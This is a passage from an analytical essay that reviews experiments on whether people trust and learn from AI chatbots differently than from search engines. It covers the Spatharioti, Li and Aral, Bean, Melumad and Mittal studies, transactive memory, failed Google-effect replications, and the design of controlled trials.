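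American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users did not differ substantively from them in either respect.

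### Rare errors in a small average difference

An average difference near zero can result when the assistant does slightly better on many questions and much worse on a few. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues separated these two kinds of question in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). In spring 2023, they asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles by finding which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences without links.

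The first four pairs were easy for the model. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | GPT-3.5 tool | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, easy pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Right choice, 4Runner pair | 47% | 93% |
| Time per pair | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The difference on the easy pairs was not significant. On the 4Runner pair, all 51 people who used the tool followed its answer, so the 27 who got a wrong answer chose wrongly and the 24 who got a right answer chose correctly. The acceptance rate was therefore 100 percent for both wrong and right answers, which leaves no sign of discernment. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement. Afterwards, the tool's users and the search users rated their results equally reliable.

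Some people avoided the error by asking differently. Among those who made a single query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. The 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate answers.

At face value, the figures imply that the tool's users do 3 points better on easy questions and 46 points worse on hard ones. These effects cancel out when about 6 percent of questions are hard, so an experiment with that mix would find an average difference of zero even though the tool's users did far worse on the hard questions. If the tool had no advantage on easy questions and 2 percent were hard, its users would do less than one point worse overall, a difference many trials would miss. The near-zero average in the UK trial is consistent with this pattern, but the trial can't confirm it because its main analysis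 doesn't separate the statements that the chatbots got wrong.

The comparison on the 4Runner pair favours search, because the researchers picked a question that the model tended to get wrong and included no matching question on which search results mislead. Earlier experiments with bad medical search results show that search can seriously mislead people too. GPT-3.5 is also very old for this field, and an assistant that looked up the specifications would probably get the 4Runner right. The finding that people didn't notice the model's error is more likely to last.

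A second experiment, with 120 participants using a tool built on the older GPT-3, tested whether color highlighting would help. Some participants saw red highlights on any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50 percent or less, and others also saw green highlights on the more certain figures. On the hard pair, 26 percent of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red highlights and 58 percent of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the easy pairs was about the same in all three groups.

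The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask again. But the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard pair, so asking again helped more than it would with an ordinary assistant, which might repeat its mistake.

### The same text with an AI label or a search label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, compared how people rated the same text when it was presented as AI output and as a search result. In January 2024 they collected Google's AI answers to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. That spring, one group of 814 Americans saw these answers labelled as generated by AI. Another group of 842 saw the same answers formatted as an ordinary Google answer box, with a statement that AI had not created them. Both groups rated how accurate, believable, biased,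 complete and trustworthy each answer was.

On average, people trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them when the answers carried the AI label. Li and Aral checked their findings with randomisation inference, which reshuffles the group assignments many times to see how often chance alone produces such a difference. The result for sharing held up, but the result for trust is fragile because its significance changed under this check.

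Like the earlier study of financial advice, this one gives little support to the idea that people accept assistants' errors because they prefer AI as such, at least among Americans in early 2024. People who used generative AI often trusted the AI answers more than non-users did, so average trust may have risen as use has spread. But people who already trusted these tools may also have used them more.

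The comparison leaves out much of what separates an assistant from a search engine, because both groups read one finished answer, while a person who searches usually sees several links that may disagree. Trust ratings also don't measure how often people accept an answer. Someone may rate an answer five out of seven for trustworthiness and still act on it because they have nothing better.

Links made people trust AI answers more, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. However, the difference between the two versions was small. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced only one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one, so someone who checked one link at random could easily have opened a valid one. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's own references there were already invented.

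Highlighting uncertain statements reduced trust in the answers and willingness to share them, even when the page also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Spatharioti and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on easy questions, which suggests that the highlighting didn't create the blanket suspicion that some misinformation warnings produce. People may rate a highlighted answer lower and still use its correct parts.

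### Controls who used their normal sources

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked participants what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, rather than an assigned search engine. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).

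When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5 percent of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for controls, so just under half of them did. Controls were also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right care, and about 43 percent of all answers were correct. As in the UK trial, this doesn't establish that the groups were equal. Each group gave 600 answers, so the margin of error on each comparison is about 6 percentage points, and a chatbot could have made people a few points better or worse at choosing care without the study detecting it.

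People using the models often missed relevant conditions, for two reasons. First, they often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Second, at most about half of those mentions led to a correct final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

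Unlike Dana, who accepted a wrong answer, many of these people received a right one and didn't use it. This failure also leaves people misinformed, but a study of gullibility alone would have missed it. Some of the advice was also dangerous. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

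Researchers can assign the control group a search engine to learn which tool works better when people have to use it, or let the group choose its own sources to learn what happens when people swap their usual habits for a chatbot. In a hypothetical study, people might identify the right medical condition 30 percent of the time with an assigned search engine, 45 percent with their usual sources and 35 percent with a chatbot. The chatbot would then be better than assigned search but worse than people's usual sources, perhaps because many people know to go to the NHS site.

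A free choice of sources is closer to the baseline that separates added credulity from displaced trust, but it isn't quite the same. Bean and colleagues recruited a sample that resembled the UK population, but people who take medical questions to an assistant may have different habits and worse alternatives. The study also required everyone to give an answer, so it leaves out people who would have looked nothing up and waited to see if the headache went away. In a country without a well-known public health site, people's usual sources might be much less reliable.

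The control group may also have seen some AI output. The study ran from August to October 2024. That autumn, Li and Aral sampled Google results in seven countries, including the UK, and found that 51 percent of health queries returned an AI summary.

The chatbot groups had to use an unfamiliar interface, while the controls used methods they had practised for years. The comparison fairly tests the effect of giving people a chatbot today, but it may underestimate how well they would do after a year of using one. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would do better too. Their data give reason to doubt it, since a model's benchmark scores were a poor predictor of how well people did with it.

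### Depth of learning

A person can pick up no false beliefs from an assistant and still learn less than she would have from search. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people used either a language model or web links to learn about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend.

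In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) found that people who had used a language model spent less time learning than those who had used Google, and felt they had learned less. The advice they then wrote was shorter, less factual and more generic. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found the advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

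*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment, which tested whether Google users had learned more deeply only because they had seen more varied information. All 1,979 participants typed one query and got the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Those who read the summary still showed shallower learning. So did people who read Google's AI Overviews instead of its ordinary links, and people who used a version of ChatGPT that added web links to its answers. People in this last group had little motivation to open the links once they had read the summary.

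Because the facts were the same, the second experiment isolates the effect of format. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine the material themselves. The difference could also arise because summary readers spent less time. Someone who learns a little less in half the time could use the other half to learn something else. Requiring both groups to spend the same amount of time would help separate the effects of format and time.

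How much this matters depends on what the person wants. Melumad recommends a language model for a quick factual answer and something else for deep knowledge. Dana wanted a quick answer, and if it had been right, knowing little else about grapefruit would have done her no harm. Shallow knowledge could make her worse at spotting the next wrong answer, but the advice participants wrote doesn't show whether that happens. Participants also earned the same amount whether their advice was good or bad, and people with something at stake might read a summary more carefully.

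Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, ran a longer study. They assigned 80 people to use either ChatGPT or Google for eight days to learn about nutrition and meal planning. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI summary. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on the topic, kept a diary of how they looked for information, and took a knowledge test at the end.

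The ChatGPT group scored 11.6 out of a possible 17 on average and the Google group 12.9. The paper gives a p-value of 0.069, which fits a test for a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.9 points worse with ChatGPT to 0.4 points better, so the trial is compatible with either substantial harm or none. The abstract nevertheless states that the ChatGPT group had worse learning outcomes.

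Dropout is a bigger problem than the p-value. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group finished, compared with 21 of 40 in the Google group. Those who stayed may differ from those who left, possibly in different ways in each group. If the most motivated learners in the ChatGPT group got frustrated and quit, the remaining scores would make ChatGPT look worse than it was.

The groups differed significantly on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. On one, which asked people to interpret a nutrition label, 57 percent of the ChatGPT group and 95 percent of the Google group answered correctly, although the groups had done about equally well on it before the eight days. On the other, about animal and plant proteins, the figures were 21 and 57 percent. Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine questions, but the diaries suggest plausible reasons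 for them. Some ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real label, and one wrote that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat".

The diaries also recorded how people judged what they read:

| Share of diary entries that mention | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
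| Taking away a ready-made product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Taking away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |

Mittal and colleagues warn against treating these figures as measurements, and people can hardly write about choosing between sources when they have only one. But the first two rows suggest how an assistant could lead people to accept more wrong answers without making them more gullible. Comparing sources is part of using a search engine, but people using an assistant have to decide to do it.

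### Results by comparator

None of these studies measured how often people accept wrong answers from both an assistant and the source it would replace. Spatharioti and colleagues come closest. They found that people accepted all 27 of the assistant's wrong answers, but they don't report how many search users came across a wrong figure or what those people did with it. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether people end up misinformed than of whether they have become more credulous. Whether assistants leave people more misinformed depends on both the comparator and the outcome measured.

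| Study | Comparator | Outcome | Result for chatbot or AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Search without AI features | Telling true political statements from false ones | 0.02 better (−0.09 to 0.13), undecided |
| Taylor and Richey | Google | Political learning | No substantive difference |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, easy pairs | Search built on Bing | Choosing the right vehicle | 95% against 92%, not significant |
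| Spatharioti and colleagues, 4Runner pair | Search built on Bing | Choosing the right vehicle | 47% against 93% |
| Li and Aral | Same text labelled as ordinary search | Trust and willingness to share | Both lower, but the trust result is fragile |
| Bean and colleagues, conditions | People's usual sources | Naming a relevant condition | At most 34.5%, against just under half |
| Bean and colleagues, care | People's usual sources | Choosing the right level of care | No significant difference, within about 6 points |
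| Melumad and Yun | Web links, in one version with the same facts | Depth of learning and quality of advice | Shallower learning and less useful advice |
| Mittal and colleagues | Google without AI summaries, for eight days | Knowledge test out of 17 | 11.6 against 12.9, not significant, with heavy dropout |

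## Transactive memory and mistaking access for knowledge

People who look things up can form mistaken beliefs about their own knowledge as well as about the world. Dana may think she knows about drug interactions when she only knows where to ask about them. Testing her answers with the assistant open would not reveal this mistake, but the mistake could make her more credulous later, because people seldom check what they think they already know. Psychologists studied this problem in search engine users long before ChatGPT, and many worries about assistants draw on that work.

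### How couples divide what they remember

In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who are close to each other develop a transactive memory, a shared system in which they remember who or what holds information rather than the information itself.

Suppose Tom looks after his family's medicines, and his wife, Dana, looks after the car and the taxes. In the encoding stage, a pharmacist explains a new prescription to them both, and Tom listens carefully while Dana lets her mind wander, because both regard medicines as his subject. In storage, Tom remembers the details and Dana remembers only that he knows them. In retrieval, she asks him. They learn who knows what from years of conversation, from seeing who deals with what, and sometimes from agreeing explicitly, for example, that Tom will remember the dentist's number.

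Two people who divide subjects between them can remember more together than either could alone, with less duplication. In experiments by the communication researcher Andrea Hollingshead, romantic partners did better than pairs of strangers on tests of shared recall because each partner could leave the other's subjects to them, whereas strangers didn't know how to divide the work.

The system depends on trust. Dana believes Tom is a reliable source on medicines, and if he knows less than she thinks, she overtrusts him. If she starts asking an assistant instead and believes it just as firmly, that trust is displaced. In Wegner's theory, people revise their idea of who knows what when an answer turns out to be wrong. But somebody has to notice the error, and a false reassurance about grapefruit juice could go unnoticed for months.

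Wegner came to think that the internet had become part of this system. "We become part of the system and we end up trusting it," he told Harvard Magazine, in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. The philosopher Bryce Huebner and others object that no transaction takes place, and that the internet is a tool, like a large reference book. Tom knows what Dana knows and relies on her for the taxes, but a search engine doesn't rely on her at all. If Tom died, some of what the couple knew would be lost, whereas losing the internet would mostly make facts slower to find.

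Assistants blur the distinction a little, because some store details from earlier conversations. One might bring up Dana's simvastatin when she asks for breakfast recipes, as Tom would. But the assistant doesn't depend on her to remember anything, and its developer can replace it overnight. The objection matters more to the theory than to the measurement of harm, because people can stop memorising what a tool stores just as they stop memorising what a spouse knows.

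### The 2011 experiments

The best-known evidence about the internet comes from *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 *Science* paper in which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner reported four experiments.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Harvard undergraduates answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block, they pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue, while holding a six-digit number in memory. If a word is already on someone's mind, its meaning should distract them and slow their response. The students were slower on words like "Google" than on words like "Target", especially after hard questions.

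In the second experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. People who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. An explicit instruction to remember made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, each person typed a series of statements and, after each one, saw a message that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder or erased it. People later recognised the exact wording of erased statements somewhat more often than that of saved ones.

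In the fourth experiment, the computer put every statement in a folder with a dull name such as "facts" or "items". People recalled 23 percent of the statements but 49 percent of the folders. The folder test was easier, which weakens the comparison with Dana remembering that Tom knows. People had to recall the statements without a prompt, whereas each folder question reminded them what the statement was about, such as an ostrich. They could also guess among a handful of folder names.

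None of the four experiments had a control group that used another kind of storage. The British Psychological Society pointed out that people might have done the same if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends, and that the memory task didn't involve the internet. The experiments compare having an external store with having none, so they can't show that the internet affects memory more than paper or another person does. Guangheng Dong and Marc Potenza made such a comparison in 2015 and found that people who had learned facts through internet searches later recalled them less accurately than people who had used an encyclopaedia, but the samples in this line of research are small.

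### The failed replications

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the first of Sparrow's four experiments. For that repeat, they tested 104 people and then another 130. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports a p-value of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 for the two rounds combined. The estimates were in the same direction as the original result but could easily have arisen by chance.

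Sparrow replied that the design differed from hers in important ways. Camerer's team showed each word several times, while her participants saw it once per block. The team used one six-digit number for a whole block instead of a new one for each word. It also used computer words from 2006, when she collected her data, and she thought words about phones would now work better. Some of these differences were hard to avoid, because her group did not give the team any materials or feedback when asked.

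Hesselmann (2020) took up her suggestions in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. The new German word list included "WLAN", "Spotify" and "Whatsapp", and 31 other people first confirmed that the words made them think of the internet. Each word appeared only once, with a new number. The study tested 117 people, and its main analysis covered the 89 who were 44 or younger.

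| Average time to name the colour | General words | Computer words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After easy questions | 830 ms | 901 ms | +71 ms |
| After hard questions | 825 ms | 821 ms | −4 ms |

Sparrow's theory predicts a larger difference after hard questions, but here it was smaller. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Unusually slow or fast responses strongly influenced these averages. Without them, the pattern turned slightly towards the prediction, by 19 milliseconds, but was still not significant. The age limit departed from the registered plan, but including everyone strengthened the case against the effect. *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty on the ‘Google effect’* (Nile Shaw, 2022) reports another failure to replicate the effect.

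Hesselmann also found problems in the original study. Its main result rested on four words, Google and Yahoo compared with Target and Nike, and each person saw each word only once per block. The paper doesn't explain why the researchers singled out those four, and if they chose the words after seeing the data, chance could have produced the result. It is also unclear whether 46 or 69 students took part.

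At the end, Hesselmann asked people what they normally do when they can't answer a hard general knowledge question. Of the 78 who replied, 73 percent said they look it up online, 18 percent ask someone and 9 percent leave it. So most of these people turn to the internet, even though hard questions didn't slow their responses to the word "Google". For questions of this kind, an assistant would mostly have replaced search.

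All these replications concern the first experiment, so they give no reason to reject the other three, which tested whether people remember less of what they expect a computer to save. The psychologists Schooler and Storm later repeated that kind of test and found the effect only in people who had first seen that the computer saved their files. This fits Wegner's theory, since Dana wouldn't leave the medicines to Tom if he kept forgetting them. If the same is true of assistants, people will leave more to an assistant the longer it goes without an obvious failure.

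Saving information on a computer can also help people remember other things. Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, presumably because they were no longer trying to remember the first. But stored information can change without its owner's knowledge. When Evan Risko and colleagues secretly altered information that people had stored, people often failed to notice and came to remember the false version. Someone who relies on an assistant's summary of her prescriptions could pick up an error in the same way.

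### What the meta-analysis combined

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate effect overall. The works they cite for their categories include Sparrow's experiments, a study of how having a smartphone nearby affects working memory, a study of reading exams on screen or on paper, and a trial of smartphone-based memory training for older adults. These studies measure different outcomes, so the overall average doesn't estimate the size of any one effect and isn't strong support for Sparrow.

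| Type of outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own mind | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Other cognitive measures | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain and body measurements | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. At 4.38, the two groups' scores would barely overlap, which is so unusual in psychology that the original data need checking. Gong and Yang also treated the 35 comparisons as independent, although some came from the same participants, and they left out unpublished work, which is more likely to include failed experiments.

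Their abstract says the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and stronger in people who know less, but neither variable is in their table of moderators, in which only region was significant. The paper reports that North Americans are more susceptible. This seems to be backwards, because positive effects mean a stronger Google effect and the figure for North America is −1.04 relative to what appears to be Asia.

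The meta-analysis therefore adds little to the experiments. Its largest clear effect is on people's confidence in their own minds, which is a separate question from memory, and better experiments have studied it.

### Does searching make people feel more knowledgeable?

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on this in *Searching for Explanations*. In the basic design, some people searched the internet for answers to questions that call for an explanation, and others had to rely on what they knew. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects without looking anything up. According to Flanagin and Lew (2022), people who had searched the web about a topic like the phases of the moon believed they were better able to answer questions on a topic like American history.

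The use of unrelated subjects is clever because it rules out real learning as the reason people feel better informed. If Dana reads about the moon and then feels better informed about the moon, she is probably right. But the reading can't have taught her anything about the American Civil War, so it gives her no reason to feel better informed about that.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions either alone or with Google. The British Psychological Society reports that they then rated statements about their memory ("I have a better memory than most people"), their thinking ("I am smart") and their ability to find things out. Google users were more confident on all three. In some of the experiments, as in Ward's earlier Harvard dissertation, *One with the Cloud*,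 people also predicted their score on a second quiz, to be taken without help. Google users predicted higher scores than the others did, although they had only looked up the answers to the first quiz.

How to explain the increase depends on what the control group did. In Ward's first experiment, the people without Google had just struggled through a quiz, so the gap between the groups might have come from their lost confidence rather than from inflated confidence among the Google users. A rating taken before the quiz would help separate these explanations. Wegner and Ward described another check in *Scientific American* in 2013. They told some people who had worked without Google that nearly all their answers were right, and the Google users still felt cleverer.

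Reading could also raise confidence, since someone who has just read several good explanations might feel ready to explain anything, wherever the text came from. Fisher and colleagues therefore gave one control group the same text without the search, and people who had searched still rated themselves higher. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same in four experiments and then narrowed down the cause. The pictures on web pages didn't explain the effect, but people who saw a list of search results with short previews, without searching, became as confident as people who had searched. Seeing part of the text beforehand may make it feel familiar when people read it, and they may mistake that familiarity for knowledge.

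| What the control group did | What could explain higher ratings among searchers |
|---|---|
| Answered from their own knowledge | More answers, more reading, a better score, or searching |
| The same, then heard they had done very well | More answers, more reading, or searching |
| Read the same text without searching | Choosing search terms, or seeing the list of results first |
| Saw the results list, then read the text | Only the act of searching, and this gap disappeared |

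Previews can't be the whole explanation, because Fisher and colleagues found higher ratings even when the searches turned up no answer. Speed may also contribute. In a question-answering experiment, Hamilton and Qi (*Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*) found that people were more confident in their own knowledge when the answer was easier to retrieve. In one of Ward's experiments, slowing Google down removed the inflation. A delay gives people time to notice that they don't know the answer.

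Feeling more knowledgeable is a mistake only if people perform worse than they expect. Fisher and colleagues didn't collect participants' answers, but a later experiment with 184 people did. Participants tended to overestimate themselves, and those who had used the internet did so by more, both before and after they answered.

Not every replication has worked. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, confirmed that people who search for one answer are more likely to search for the next, but found no conclusive evidence that searching changes what people think they know. This is weaker than evidence of no effect, for the same reason that the UK trial of chatbots couldn't establish equality with search. Researchers writing in Serious Science suggest that access might even have the opposite effect, because the pleasure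 of finding the right answer online could make people less keen to offer their own. Searching probably does inflate people's sense of what they know in some conditions, but the size and cause of the effect remain unsettled.

Mistaking access for knowledge could do harm that outlasts the conversation. Suppose that six months from now Dana "knows" that grapefruit juice is harmless and has forgotten who told her. If she then reads that her assistant had been giving bad advice about drugs, she has no reason to connect the news with her own belief. The same would be true if she had taken the falsehood from the old health page, so this is added harm from the assistant only if assistants make people more likely than search does to mistake what they were told for what they already knew.

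### What assistants might add

The two explanations above make opposite predictions about assistants. If ease and speed inflate people's sense of what they know, assistants should inflate it more than a list of links does, because they leave the user almost nothing to do. If the previews are responsible, assistants might inflate it less, since their answers usually come without a list of hits to skim. Today's search pages complicate the comparison because an AI summary at the top offers much of the same ease.

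Few experiments have measured self-assessed knowledge in both an assistant group and a search group, though two studies from the previous section come close. In Melumad's study, people who used a language model felt they had learned less than people who used Google, and they were right, at least about the direction of the difference. Taylor and Richey found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google users in how confident they were in what they had learned. So the existing evidence doesn't support the idea that assistants inflate people's sense of their knowledge more than search does.

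This evidence is weak, though, because both studies asked about the subject people had just looked up. Neither asked about unrelated subjects, as Fisher did, or had people predict how they would later score without help, as Ward did, the measures that revealed the problem with search. Experiments that compare chatbot users only with unaided people don't fill this gap. They find that people are more confident with a chatbot, even when it is wrong, but Fisher and Ward found much the same with Google.

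### Losing the skill itself

People might overrate their knowledge and also lose some of the ability they had. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at MIT followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed their judgements with an AI system, and then judged new items on their own. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points with the AI, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by about 15 points.

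A fall of 15 points is large, and people need discernment to catch an assistant's errors. But all the participants used the AI, so the only baseline is their own earlier performance. They may have become bored with judging headlines by the fourth week, or the later items may have been harder. If a group without AI had judged the same items on the same schedule and fallen by 10 points, for example, the AI would account for only 5 of the 15. If that group had instead improved by 5 points through practice, the AI would account for 20. Without such a group, the study can't show how much of the fall the AI caused.

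The experiments by Liu and colleagues are stronger on this point because their control group never had an assistant. But the other participants used one for only about ten minutes, which is too short to lose a skill in the ordinary sense, so their worse results afterwards may reflect a drop in effort. Together the two studies make a lasting loss plausible, but neither demonstrates it. Neither included a group that used search instead, so they can't show whether four weeks of looking up every suspicious headline would have had the same effect.

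Even if the AI caused the whole loss, people who usually have it available could still be more accurate overall. Let w be the share of judgements they make with the AI, and suppose that both changes are measured from their original accuracy. The gain and the loss cancel out when:

21 × w = 15 × (1 − w)

This gives a w of about 42 percent. People who used the AI for that share of their judgements would be right as often as before, and using it for more would make them right more often. If the 21 points are instead measured from their reduced unaided accuracy, the AI would be only 6 points more accurate than they were at the start, and they would need it for about 71 percent of their judgements to be right as often as before.

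Wegner's couples accept the same trade-off. After ten years of leaving the taxes to Dana, Tom is surely worse at them than when he was single, and nobody would call the marriage an epistemic harm for that. But he knows he can't do them and would get help if she were away. If an assistant's users lose a skill but, like Ward's Google users, expect to do well without help, they won't know when they need it.

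## Study designs that separate added credulity from displaced trust

The four-week MIT study had no control group. To add one, the researchers would have had to decide whether its members should search, talk to a person or get no help. Clinical researchers have argued for decades about what a control group should receive.

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel of experts on control groups in trials of behavioural treatments, such as talking therapy or help with giving up smoking. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019) set out the panel's advice in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*. The panel agreed unanimously that the trial's main purpose should decide what the control group gets. Freedland and colleagues observe that many disputes about control groups are really disputes about what the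 trial is for. A reviewer who insists on a different control group may leave the researchers with a trial that can't answer their question.

| Control group in a clinical trial | Equivalent for assistants | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | People answer alone | Whether the assistant changes beliefs at all |
| Placebo | The same answer without one feature, such as the AI label | Whether that feature makes people accept answers |
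| Active control | A search engine or a pharmacist | Which source serves people better if they have to use it |
| Usual care | Whatever people would normally do, including nothing | What changes when people get the assistant |

To test whether people believe the same error more readily from an assistant than from a web page, a study needs something like a placebo group. It needs a different control group, one that receives usual care, to test whether assistants have left people with more false beliefs.

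Which differences between the groups to remove also depends on the study's purpose. Freedland and colleagues imagine a trial comparing a ten-session therapy with an established six-session one. Giving both the same number of sessions, as critics might want, would prevent the trial from showing which therapy works better in the form that patients receive. Similarly, a study of what happens when people switch from search to an assistant shouldn't make both groups spend equal time, because people switch partly to save time.

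Placebos are hard to build for anything complicated. In one trial that Freedland and colleagues describe, researchers compared therapy for recurrent depression with patient education, to see whether the therapy did more than provide attention. But the education sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and only 73 percent of patients completed at least 12 of them, compared with 87 percent for the therapy, so the trial in effect compared two different treatments. An assistant with its fluency removed would have the same problem as a placebo over several weeks, because people would get bored and leave. Placebo-style comparisons are easier in short experiments where everyone sees a fixed answer.

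### Crossing sources with right and wrong answers

In a short experiment of this kind, researchers write one right and one wrong answer to each of, say, 40 health questions. They show each answer, with the same wording, in a chat window, on a search page or in a message from a pharmacist. They randomly choose which version each participant sees, then ask what she believes. The experiment is called factorial because it covers all six combinations of source and answer type.

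Suppose people accept 80 percent of the wrong answers in the chat window and 75 percent of the same answers on the search page. Added credulity relative to search is 5 points, because people would have accepted the other 75 percent on the search page anyway. Comparing how often people accept the right answers in each setting shows whether they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just accepted more of both.

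A difference of 5 points takes a large study to detect. For two acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the number of wrong answers needed per source is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 80 and 75 percent, n is about 1,090. With rates of 80 and 50 percent, it is only about 36. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* had around 60 final conversations for each combination of adviser and truth, which is enough to detect a drop from 80 to about 57 percent but not a much smaller one.

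The formula assumes independent answers, but one person's answers are correlated because some people believe most things. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between them is r, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many answers. With three wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,090 answers become about 1,740, from 580 people per source. Showing everyone all the sources would reduce the number of people needed, but someone who notices a mistake by the chatbot may then become suspicious of the search page too. Recruiting more people also doesn't make up for having too few questions.

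*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports the closest existing experiment to this design, but its advisers wrote their own arguments. The AI used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the human advisers.

Live advisers were also hard to manage in this experiment. Of the 141 people advised by the AI, 66 had been meant for a human adviser but were moved when no partner turned up within three minutes. People who take part at quiet times may differ from others, although the AI kept its advantage when the researchers excluded these 66. The AI also sometimes conceded instead of defending its assigned side, and the researchers dropped the six questions on which this happened most. Answers written in advance avoid both problems, but they don't allow participants and advisers to argue with each other.

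The conversations compared within such an experiment need the same mix of right and wrong answers. To test whether a good record made advisers more persuasive, the researchers had planned to compare first conversations with last ones. But about 80 percent of the first conversations in that comparison involved a true answer, compared with half of the last ones, and true answers were easier to defend. In the planned comparison, the AI's success rate rose from 83 to 90 percent, which was not statistically significant. Against first conversations with an even mix, it rose from 74 to 90 percent, which was just significant, though the rise was not significant in a further version of the analysis.

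One weakness in the design of a factorial experiment is that researchers usually make about half the answers wrong to save money. Participants who notice may become warier than they would be with an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. Making only a tenth of the answers wrong would be more realistic, but researchers would then need 10,900 answers per source to get 1,090 wrong ones.

The other weakness is that participants have to look at whatever the researchers show them, whereas at home Dana decides whether to ask anyone about grapefruit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates seeking advice from relying on it, using a forecasting game in which participants act as city managers. In one part, advice appears automatically, so the researchers can measure how far people rely on it. In another, people have to enter a code within a time limit to see what a personal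 AI recommends, so the researchers can measure whether they seek its advice.

### Randomising access to an assistant

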